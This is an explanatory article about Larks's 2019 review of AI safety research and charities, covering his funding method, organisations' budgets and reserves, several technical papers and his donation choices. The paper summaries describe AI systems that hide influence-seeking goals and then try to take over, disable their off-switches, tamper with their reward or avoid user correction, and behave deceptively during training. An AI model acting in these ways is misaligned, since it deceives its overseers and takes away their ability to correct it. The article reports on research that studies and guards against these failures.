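# Larks's 2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison

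## What is the 2019 review, and how did it judge organisations?

The 2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison is a donor's survey of a year's AI safety research and the groups that produced it. Its author, who uses the pen name Larks, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 December 2019 and cross-posted it to LessWrong, another discussion site. It was the fourth in a yearly series he began in 2016. For each organisation, Larks summarised its publications and gave its spending and reserves where he could get them. He closed with the groups he meant to fund, written in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could make up their own minds first. The forum's estimated reading time is 64 minutes, and Larks advised against reading the review from start to finish. He labelled the papers with nineteen hashtags so that people could search for the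 subjects that interested them.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Larks mostly wrote "AI safety", by which he meant nearly the same field. His interest in it came from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. He referred newcomers to an introduction in Vox for the argument that advanced AI poses such a risk, rather than making it himself. In the 2016 edition, he had said he was writing for people who had already decided to focus on AI risk. He did not address whether a dollar does more good there or against malaria.

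The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time. Its best-known charity evaluator is GiveWell. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) explains that GiveWell covers only charities it can evaluate rigorously, usually in global health, and that most of its top charities fight malaria or parasitic worms. The same guide refers busy donors interested in AI safety to Larks's review.

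Larks compared his role to GiveWell's and to a securities analyst's. The second comparison is closer, because he had a background in institutional investment and, like an analyst, worked from public documents and tried to put together facts that were each well known. Analysts can measure profits and GiveWell can measure years of life, but Larks conceded in the 2016 edition that he had no such unit, because nobody can directly measure how far a piece of research has lowered the chance of catastrophe. His evaluations were therefore always going to involve a lot of judgement.

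### From papers to a verdict

For each group, Larks read the papers that its people had led from roughly December 2018 to November 2019. The review came out in mid-December, too early to cover that month's papers, so he tried to include the previous December's instead, but was not sure he had caught them all. Papers in this field often have authors at several organisations. In 2016 he had reasoned that the first author usually does most of the work, and the 2019 review generally lists a paper under the lead author's group and notes who else took part.

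He then asked what a paper added and whether someone with no interest in safety would have produced it anyway. He gave more weight to work that only a safety-minded researcher would do. Nine summaries end with the sentence "Overall I thought this was an excellent paper", which is the closest thing to a grade in the review.

Comparing a group's output with its budget gives a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. Donors need to know what the next dollar will buy, which can be very different. A superb group that already has all the money it can use has high average cost-effectiveness but would achieve little with more. Larks's 2016 edition describes the average as a starting point, to be followed by whatever might push the marginal figure up or down. For much of that second step in 2019, he used a measure of reserves, which he treated as a sign of urgency. He weighed output, budget and reserves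 "subjectively", in his own word, and never combined them into a score.

The reserves figure is usually called runway, the number of years an organisation could run on what it has:

runway = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ planned 2020 budget

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $2.15 million in 2020, which gives 2.2 years of funding. Larks called this calculation very naïve and its results only suggestive. The 2018 edition had subtracted committed annual funding from the budget before dividing, so the two years' figures are not directly comparable. The number also meant little for some university groups. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, for example, told Larks that it has to fund each employee fully for several years ahead.

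Larks did not fully accept that a charity needed donations if its reason was wanting much more than about 18 months of runway (the time its reserves would last). He argued that money held in reserve could be funding research now, and that future donors can pay for future work. Large reserves also free an organisation from having to convince donors of its value, which raises the risk of its "going rogue". A group with a year's reserves in December will also have whatever it raises in the giving season, so it has a margin before it must ask again. In 2018 he had set the limit at one year. He also argued then that if donors want lower reserves than a charity does, the charity may cut its activity to make the money last. Donors then decide that the smaller operation needs less in reserve, and this repeats until the over-cautious charity has no budget and the money has gone to groups that turn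 it into research faster.

Two readers objected to this, and I think their case is better than his. Seth Baum, co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), one of the groups under review, replied in a personal capacity that short reserves could bias the field away from senior people. Someone with a family, a mortgage and better-paid options elsewhere has reason to avoid an employer that may run out of money, even if its work is excellent. Another reader appealed to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Organisations with small reserves have to look impressive soon, and those that don't try to are less likely to survive, so selection alone would fill the field with groups that are good at looking impressive in the short term. This objection is especially strong against a reviewer who judges by one year's papers. Larks saw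 half the problem, and wrote that he hoped output did not vary too much from year to year. But he had no answer to the possibility that annual judging and small reserves together would change what groups chose to work on.

### Why organisations and not people

Instead of judging organisations, a donor could find researchers who do good work and pay them directly. Larks considered this idea in 2016, using Scott Garrabrant as his example. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit then known for mathematical work on alignment. Larks greatly admired a MIRI paper on logical induction.

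His first reason was that rating organisations keeps them accountable for what they do with the money. His second was that donors should judge institutions even if individual skill is all that matters to research output. If broadly the same people get hired anyway, it makes little difference which organisation employs them, and a donor gains nothing by looking past the institution. If organisations differ in whom they hire, the donor still has to judge the institutions. This argument overlooks researchers whom no organisation has hired, and it is not obvious that "broadly the same people" would find jobs whichever groups got the funding.

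The same outlook made Larks wary of judging a group by its newest staff. Open Philanthropy, which advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on their giving, was the largest funder in the area. When it evaluated MIRI, it asked to focus on papers by recent recruits, on the theory that extra money pays for extra people. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake. Investors worry about companies that "buy growth" to cover weakness in the core business, and a research group might likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders slow down.

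### What counted in a group's favour

Several of Larks's preferences shaped his verdicts as much as the arithmetic did. He set out most of them in a methodology section largely carried over from the year before.

Larks trusted results more than reputation. Many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote, followed a sort of Great Man theory, looking for someone really clever who "gets it". He saw some merit in this, but feared that it gave too much money to skilled talkers and the funders' own friends. He accepted that judging by past output puts young organisations at a disadvantage. His solution, borrowed from the stock market, was for people with close knowledge to fund new organisations, and for less expert funders with more money to take over as those organisations matured and their quality became easier to verify. He considered himself an outsider, without access to the private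 documents in which much of the field's discussion took place by 2019.

Larks gave papers much more weight than outreach. This was partly for convenience, since interest in AI safety had grown a great deal and nobody could tell whom to credit. He also thought that research itself helped the field grow. In his view, researchers identify interesting problems, which draw in new people through altruism or curiosity. Researchers then solve some of these problems, which earns the field credibility and prestige and draws in more people, and the cycle repeats. Larks called this the research flywheel, and liked it because research produces both findings and recruits. If he was right, a separate budget for outreach seems much less necessary.

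The flywheel does not include work on strategy. Larks found that most such pieces added little, and suspected that people already involved in the field would write them whether or not anyone paid. He made an exception for technical strategy, such as which of two research programmes is more promising. He kept this preference after the 2019 edition, and people continued to debate it. In a discussion under *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, one participant called strategy research pretty important but said that most write-ups of it had not enlightened him much, whereas technical ones fairly often had. He thought this was because strategy research is difficult. This explanation is more charitable than Larks's, and a donor who accepts it should look for the rare person who can do strategy well.

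Larks valued technical work most but acknowledged that, as a non-expert, he was much better placed to assess non-technical work. He generally did not check the proofs in the papers he reviewed, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

He was more sceptical about policy than about strategy. He argued that governments consult outside experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so no useful rule on AI will come before leading machine-learning researchers agree that they want one. Campaigning for regulation too early could antagonise these researchers, who might group safety advocates with opponents of genetically modified food and come to see safety rules as a burden to evade. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably had negative expected value. The only case he could think of where scientists were fairly content with punitive safety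 rules was nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised the alarm were scientists.

Baum, whose father had been an engineer in the nuclear industry, replied that many scientists and engineers in that industry are not content at all. They think exaggerated fears of radiation have held nuclear power to a much higher standard than fossil fuels. He offered recombinant DNA as a better example. This corrects Larks's example but not his principle, since Baum agreed that regulation works best when the scientists buy into it. His other two points are stronger objections. The first is that much AI policy restricts nobody. It coordinates, harmonises standards or sets directions for research, which gives researchers little to resent. The second is that AI was still "under the radar" of voters and campaign donors in American politics, which he thought gave expert insiders an unusual chance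 to have influence. Larks's argument is about adversarial regulation, but he applied it to all policy work.

He was also doubtful about attempts to connect existential risk with the nearer problems of AI. He saw accidents with self-driving cars as local tragedies that companies have every incentive to prevent. Fears of mass unemployment seemed exaggerated to him, at least until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can, and then there would be bigger worries. He considered disputes over algorithmic bias essentially political, though with some connection to the problem of teaching machines human values. He based these judgements on a general rule that safety research is worth less to a donor if it also makes AI more capable, and less again if commercial development would have produced it anyway.

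Larks wanted research to be free to read and gave less credit for books sold at market price, whose authors already earn from sales. He found secret research harder to judge, and it mattered a good deal to his decision on MIRI. Baum answered that the main readers of a specialist paper usually have journal access already, that open-access journals often charge authors hundreds or thousands of dollars, and that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would probably have received far less attention without a major publisher. They agreed that organisations should at least put their papers on their own websites, which a surprising number did not.

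They also disagreed about peer review. Larks thought the field's growth had brought in a lot of weak work, including many papers that amount to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at stopping it. Baum found significantly better work inside peer-reviewed journals than outside them. A third reader pointed out that journals sort papers by quality as well as accepting or rejecting them, and that few people read the weak journals. A LessWrong commenter asked what was wrong with using machine learning to learn ethics, and suggested that even a clear refutation would be useful for recruiting. Larks described himself as conflict-averse and said he would mostly follow the convention of ignoring poor work, so a paper's absence from the review, or a bland two-line summary, may mean he had a low opinion of it.

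Lastly, Larks mildly preferred groups outside the Berkeley area, which he called expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional. He disliked the concentration of AI safety groups there and believed that many funders favoured projects near home. Baum would not comment on the Bay Area but said GCRI had found a lot of value in working with people outside the usual hubs.

### Why there was no GiveWell for AI safety

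One commenter asked why this field had no GiveWell-style evaluator, when a single donor was doing the job in his spare time. The reply was that GiveWell builds explicit quantitative models on a large body of evidence, while the effects of organisations working on the long-term future won't be known for a long time. Eevee (2023) asked the question again in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, and this time Larks answered it himself. He said he had done a version of this for many years, but it had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work and he had never been clear how many people it helped.

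Ozzie Gooen noted in that thread that very few funders supply the vast majority of the money, whereas GiveWell exists for many smaller donors. Gooen also noted that people in the field are friendly with one another, and that candid evaluation is lacking as a result. Another obstacle is how quickly the field changes. A commenter in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* observed that GiveWell relies on studies that took longer to run than most of the AI safety field has existed, while a line of safety research can go in and out of fashion within a few years.

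In Eevee's thread, Thomas Larsen tried to show what a numerical estimate might look like. He was then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from small donors' pooled money. He measured impact in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. He gave a campaign for a law on the training of advanced models a 4% chance of success, and guessed that the law would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That gives 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms. He also estimated the value of a year's work by an average graduate of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He assumed that 3,000 person-years had so far solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what survival required. That gives 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or a little under two microdooms. Larsen called both estimates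 terrible but better than nothing. He had arbitrarily raised the number of person-years from 1,000 to 3,000 because the original figure seemed low, and using 1,000 instead would triple the estimate for the researcher.

Another commenter, CEvans, thought that numbers with such wide error bars would mislead the less informed donors they were meant for. Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, responded to the broader complaint that this kind of work gets no feedback at all. He said that averting extinction provides none, but that projects have earlier steps that do. Papers are one such step, and Larks had chosen to count them.

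### Disclosures

Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, under its earlier name, and had briefly volunteered at Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation. He did not evaluate two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because of conflicts of interest, but he still described their grants. Otherwise he declared no financial ties beyond his own donations, and no romantic involvement with anyone who had ever worked at the other organisations. He had already raised the issue of such relationships in 2016, when he complained about the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI and said that analysts should not normally share a house with the people they assess, or date their coworkers.

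Larks showed draft sections to representatives of twelve of the groups. He also asked the Long-Term Future Fund for corrections, but had not received all of them when he published. This practice catches errors, but it also gives each organisation a chance to promote its own work. MIRI suggested that he mention one of its papers, which a leading philosophy journal had just accepted. Larks included it and told readers that MIRI had asked him to.

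## What did it report about the organisations and research of 2019?

Larks covered eighteen organisations and three funders, and gave some much more space than others. He summarised eleven publications from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, eight from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and two from MIRI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises the US government, got two short paragraphs and no papers. It had launched that year with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and Larks assumed that it needed no more donations. Such a short entry makes sense in a guide for donors, but anyone reading the review as a survey would learn almost nothing about one of the field's richest new groups.

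### Who was doing what

Much of the published work came from universities. At FHI, Eric Drexler argued in a long report that advanced AI will arrive as many specialised services, not as one general-purpose agent. CHAI concentrated on how machines can learn what people want. Philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute wrote about decision theory and moral uncertainty. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, worked mainly on near-term issues. CSER's subjects ranged from animal feed to debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and Larks worried that this breadth made the group less effective.

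Among the independent non-profits, MIRI did mathematical work that Larks thought few others would do, though it now kept most of its results private. GCRI published less than before despite hiring a second full-time employee, and attributed the drop partly to timing and partly to a new emphasis on quality. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how and when AI might advance, told Larks that it had not yet published most of its work from that year.

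Ought, in San Francisco, was testing a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that people could supervise AI on hard tasks by splitting each task into pieces small enough to check. It first had groups of people build up answers this way, and in 2019 it moved on to having them evaluate existing answers. Larks thought the new task was significantly easier, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. He suspected that generating answers had gone worse than Ought expected, partly because the trees of sub-questions grew extremely large. He did not count this against Ought, because a negative result would still be useful.

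The two company laboratories were OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose writing could pass for a person's if the reader wasn't concentrating. OpenAI withheld the model at first for fear that people would misuse it, then released larger versions in stages. Outside researchers at least partly reproduced GPT-2, but staff from OpenAI and MIRI persuaded them not to publish their copy. Larks doubted that the model could do much harm, and he had the impression that many people thought OpenAI was grandstanding. He still called the delay a "noble effort" to get researchers talking about when to release their work.

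Larks also listed Christiano's post "What failure looks like" under OpenAI. It describes two ways alignment might go wrong that differ from the classic story of a machine that rapidly improves itself. In one, people get better at optimising but still can't specify what they want, so the world drifts towards targets that are easy to measure. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence. They hide this at first, then abruptly try to take over, probably when a catastrophe has weakened people's ability to stop them. Larks found the post insightful.

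DeepMind's best-known result of the year was an agent that beat strong human players at the video game StarCraft II. An AI Impacts analysis persuaded Larks that the agent owed much of its success to unfair advantages, such as its clicking speed and wider view of the game.

### The money

Larks obtained comparable dollar figures for six established groups. The Effective Altruism Foundation appears in place of the Foundational Research Institute because the two shared finances. The institute studies how to avoid very bad outcomes from AI.

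| Group | Spent in 2019 | Budget for 2020 | Cash and pledges | Runway (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6,000,000 | $6,800,000 | $9,350,000 | 1.4 |
| CHAI | $2,000,000 | $2,150,000 | $4,650,000 | 2.2 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | $1,125,000 | $995,000 | $1,430,000 | 1.4 |
| Ought | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,800,000 | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | $316,398 | $325,000 | $269,590 | 0.8 |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 | 1.2 |

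Their spending in 2019 adds up to about $10.7 million, and MIRI spent more than half of it. The field as a whole spent a good deal more. The total leaves out CSER and the Global Priorities Institute, which reported about £801,000 and £600,000 for the 2018–19 year. It also leaves out Leverhulme, CSET, the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and FHI, which did not answer Larks's emails about donations.

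A commenter on the EA Forum questioned MIRI's figure, surprised at the rise from $3.75 million in 2018, and calculated that $6 million for 18 staff came to about $333,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff, which lowers the figure to $200,000. Most of the growth in spending since 2017 came from doubling the staff, and eight people had joined in 2019. The commenter then estimated pay and related costs for 2020 at $182,000 per employee. The officer said this was too high because it included money for future hires, interns and contractors, and accepted a revised estimate of about $142,000. The officer also expected 2019 spending to be a little under $6 million, so the table slightly overstates it.

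A few donors funded many of these groups. Open Philanthropy had funded at least four of the six in the table. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helped the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn give away money, made about $1.6 million in grants in the year to November 2019, including $600,000 to MIRI. It then passed this work to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the same people advised. The only other funder the review listed was the Long-Term Future Fund.

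### The nine works he called excellent

Three of the nine came from outside the organisations Larks was assessing, so praise for them could not help a donor choose between those organisations. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled a race to build AGI and found that few teams would compete if the winner took everything. Jacob Steinhardt wrote an overview of technical alignment research. Kelsey Piper wrote the Vox introduction that Larks recommended to newcomers.

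Two more papers came from FHI. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that divides its wealth between consumption and safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and spend more on safety, so faster growth can shorten a dangerous period. Ryan Carey tested quantilization, in which a system picks at random from its better-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. This limits the harm when the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. Larks noted that the method sometimes did worse than simple imitation.

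CHAI had two of the remaining four papers, and MIRI and DeepMind had one each. All four are technical and are about objectives. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function determines how much it gets. Each paper deals with a different way the result can differ from what people intended.

### Inferring what people want

Designers who can't write down the right reward function can try to infer it from human behaviour. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. For example, a student might allow two weeks for a paper and miss the deadline because they misjudged the time. A system that assumes the student plans well might infer that they enjoy working through the night.

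In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's goals and their planning mistakes together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, because any goal is consistent with the observed behaviour if the planner ignores the goal and always produces that behaviour.

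Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, researchers know the person's true goals in some of the tasks. They train a neural network to imitate the person's planning in those tasks, then use it to infer the person's goals in the others from their behaviour. In the other, researchers know none of the goals but assume that the person plans close to optimally. They train the network on a simulated optimal planner, then adjust the network and the inferred goals together.

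They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids. Some had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and half also acted with random noise. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goal. The version with some known goals averaged 89.5%, and the version without them averaged 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed random slips and 67.0% when it assumed perfect planning.

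However, a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained on known goals. The exact planner also did better on all five kinds of biased person without noise, despite wrongly assuming they were optimal. It did much worse on most of the noisy ones, scoring below 10% on two. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, and concluded that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases.

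Larks's account was more favourable. He thought the paper showed that learning values and biases together is possible in practice, though he admitted he didn't really understand why it had worked. He also thought the version with known goals relied on behaviour guaranteed to be optimal, and objected that people are often at their most irrational about important things such as love. But that version only requires researchers to know what someone wants in some tasks. The person can pursue those goals badly, and the network is supposed to learn the mistakes they make.

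### Limiting the damage from a wrong reward

Designers can correct a bad reward function once they notice the problem, unless the agent has already done something irreversible. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed making agents avoid actions that greatly change what they could achieve later. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and measures how each action affects the agent's ability to pursue them.

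Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward, counting later rewards for slightly less, that the agent could earn under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

R is the designers' possibly mistaken reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. The scale, usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), corrects for the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because avoiding shutdown preserves its ability to pursue almost every objective.

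Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet unrelated to its task. The full method passed all five tests. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed the first three, and an earlier method for avoiding side effects failed the tests with the off-switch and the vase. As few as five auxiliary functions were enough, even though they were random and did not include the correct objective.

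This surprised Larks, who could not see how the method escaped Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. It escapes because it relies on requirements that different objectives share, rather than on inferring what people want. A broken vase is bad for every objective that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random objectives will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

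The evidence was narrow, since the agents that passed every test had perfect models of tiny worlds. A version that learned without a model disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead. Waiting one step made little difference, since it could still disable the switch on the next step. In the paper's worked example, with the discount rate used in the experiments, the penalty comes to 1 when it should be 250. Later work includes *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which adds a way to adjust λ while the system runs.

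Larks credited the paper to CHAI, which had supported it, although Turner, the lead author, was at Oregon State University.

### Tampering with the reward

Even a good reward function fails if the agent can interfere with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studied when an agent has a reason to do so. The 2021 revision distinguishes between changing the reward function itself and feeding it false information. A self-driving car would be feeding it false information if it exploited a GPS fault to appear to have arrived.

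They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decisions through their effects to its reward. If no path from a decision to the reward passes through some part of the system, the agent can't gain reward by influencing that part. A path shows only that the agent might gain, so the diagrams can rule out a motive for tampering but can't prove that one exists.

Their main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. People want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards directly. An ordinary agent makes the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collects them all.

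A natural remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives more reward. But if the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it will protect the one it has. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent which ignores this change in its later actions when it plans has no reason to tamper or to avoid correction. It leaves the tiles alone, accepts the user's correction if they meet, and gathers diamonds.

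Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's corrections as evidence about what the user really wants. This gives the agent a reason to seek corrections, but it might also interrogate the user by force or dismiss a correction it judges uninformative.

The designers can deal with false information by basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera still has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because that helps it predict what it will see later. The approach works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

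Larks liked the example and the breadth of the paper, but thought that many of the solutions were fairly standard ideas in AI safety. Everitt and colleagues agree that most of them had appeared before, and describe their contribution as working out the assumptions each one needs to succeed. They leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### A trained model with its own objective

A system can also end up pursuing something other than its reward, even if the reward is right and nobody has tampered with it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when this might happen. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches for a network that scores well. If the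 resulting network also works by searching, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

The network's objective need not match the one used in training. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully go to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the network's objective to the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers want, and Everitt and colleagues describe their paper as entirely about outer alignment.

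To explain why training might produce such a network, Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose that training can supply a total of P units of optimization, and that the network will face N situations that each need a different response. Training can prepare responses in advance, but it has to spread that effort across all N. It can instead spend f(x) units on building a network that does x units of searching whenever it runs. The optimization available in each situation is then:

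(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Adding a unit of search is worthwhile as long as training needs fewer than N units to build it. The more varied the world, the more useful it is for training to produce a network that does its own searching. The authors describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions.

They also described several ways a network could do well in training with the wrong objective. For example, a cleaning robot might value sweeping dusty floors, and later scatter the dust so it could sweep again. They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a capable network behaves as though it shared the training objective while pursuing another. They gave no experimental examples, and said the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

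Larks accepted that the work was necessarily theoretical, and correctly reported that varied environments make mesa-optimizers more likely. But he defined a mesa-optimizer as "a sub-agent of an optimizer that is itself an optimizer", and compared it to a company's subsidiary. A LessWrong reader called this a poor description, because a mesa-optimizer is just a trained model that carries out a search. The reader was right, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against this misunderstanding. The comparison fails because a parent company sets up a subsidiary on purpose, whereas training keeps whatever scores well. The network itself is the mesa-optimizer, so there is no second agent inside it for a researcher to find and remove.

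## Where did Larks decide to give, and do his reasons hold up?

Larks planned to give to CHAI, Ought, GCRI and, for the first time, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He did not plan to give to MIRI, which he had supported for many years. His conclusions, which he published in encoded form, give a reason for each decision but no amounts or ranking.

| Recipient | Decision | His reason |
|---|---|---|
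| CHAI | Give again | Its output impressed him, and there were few ways to fund technical safety work |
| Ought | Give | It seemed very valuable, and was another of those few ways |
| GCRI | Give | It had achieved a lot on a low budget before, and its fall in output might be a matter of timing |
| LTFF | Give | It could reach small projects that small donors couldn't otherwise fund |
| MIRI | Decline | It disclosed too little and already had a large budget |
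| FHI | Decline | It did some of the best research, but he wasn't convinced it needed more money |
| CSER | Decline | Its research was not focused enough for a donation meant for AI risk |
| AI Impacts | Wait | He wanted to see the results of its larger projects |
| AI Safety Camp | Undecided | He knew too little about its finances |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | Decline | Both did excellent work, but small donors could not meaningfully support it |

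AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme in which newcomers spend ten days on research, had not answered Larks's enquiry about donating. He also wanted to fund doctoral students, but knew of few practical ways for an individual to do so. One commenter replied, also in rot13, that choosing scholarship holders would be much like choosing interns, which CHAI and FHI already did.

### What decided each case

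The size of a group's reserves did not determine whether Larks gave to it. CHAI had enough funding for 2.2 years, the longest runway of the six groups with comparable figures and well over the 18 months he thought sufficient. He admitted that this made a donation less urgent, but gave anyway. MIRI had 1.4 years, just under 18 months, and AI Impacts had only 0.8, but he gave to neither. Of the six groups, the three he chose had an average runway of about 1.4 years, compared with 1.2 for the three he passed over.

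His ratings of individual papers don't explain his choices either. He called six works by the reviewed organisations excellent. Two were from CHAI, four were from groups he turned down, and none were from Ought or GCRI.

Larks valued technical research most, and he seems to have chosen CHAI and Ought largely by ruling out other groups. OpenAI and DeepMind had wealthy backers, FHI seemed to be short of talent rather than money, and MIRI kept most of its results private. He had no financial information for AI Safety Camp, which left CHAI and Ought as the only technical groups.

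This is a weak argument for CHAI. CHAI had more than twice its 2020 budget in cash and pledges, so a new donation would probably have gone into the kind of large reserve that Larks objected to. The shortage of alternatives explains why a donor set on technical work would choose CHAI, but it does not show that CHAI could use the money. Larks might have replied that runway matters little for some university groups, but he did not make that argument for CHAI.

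Ought had a better claim. It planned to raise its spending from $1 million to $2.5 million and had $1.8 million in hand, which left it $700,000 short of a year's budget. But its short runway came from this planned expansion, since that money would have lasted 1.8 years at its 2019 rate of spending. A donor who treats a short runway as a sign of urgency will favour groups that plan to grow quickly, and needs a separate reason to think the growth is worthwhile.

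The donation to GCRI is the hardest to reconcile with his method. GCRI's spending rose from $140,000 to $250,000 while its output fell. Larks turned down CSER for its lack of focus, but only one of the three GCRI publications he summarised was mainly about AI, a similar share to CSER's three out of eleven. The other two covered asteroid deflection and how to analyse catastrophic risks in general. However, GCRI was much cheaper to run, and Larks was relying on its earlier record. His support was also provisional, as he said he would definitely want to see more the following year. He had no equivalent way to check on MIRI, whose unpublished work might never appear.

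### The dispute over MIRI's secret research

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained its policy of non-disclosure by default in *2018 Update* (2018). MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Its new research included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI thought systems trained by gradient descent would be too opaque to align.

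Soares worried that ideas for making AI safer might also make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones would. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's findings were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's findings were more like probability theory, publishing them could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

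The worry also made many of MIRI's researchers shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea first and judge later whether it was safe to release. Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much in the meantime. He compared MIRI's early work to Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

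Soares also acknowledged that MIRI would have more trouble recruiting and would get less outside feedback, and that donors would find it harder to judge whether its work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full, but thought it could cope with them, partly because money was less of a constraint than it had been. MIRI had therefore knowingly accepted the loss of donors like Larks.

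Larks agreed with part of this reasoning. He did not want researchers to publish dangerous ideas to win funding. If saving the world required secret research, someone had to do it, and he wasn't sure anyone was much better placed than MIRI. But he thought giving money to people because they say they are doing good things invites abuse. A group might keep quiet because it has nothing worth publishing, because it enjoys believing it has exciting secrets, or because it is doing something bad. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested to him that they at least believed in their work. He pointed out, however, that talented and reclusive teams have often spent years on something pointless.

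Larks also worried that hiding the best work could make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it, and that MIRI seemed cut off from academic philosophy. Two philosophers had recently criticised MIRI's decision theory. Larks thought most of their objections failed, but they convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work those researchers were criticising. He suspected that secrecy had made this isolation worse. He could imagine trusting secret research to people of impeccable morals whose moral code he understood, but he did not think MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard.

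Ben Pace replied on LessWrong that he did not worry about MIRI abusing secrecy in its research. He had supported MIRI because he trusted how its leaders thought. Its papers had mostly confused him, so he lost little when they stopped. He also thought few outsiders had checked the work when it was public. He did not take silence as a sign that MIRI had nothing to show, because it had once spent almost six months deciding whether to release its work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Pace had already called the secrecy policy "quite sensible" in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), where he stressed the value of focus.

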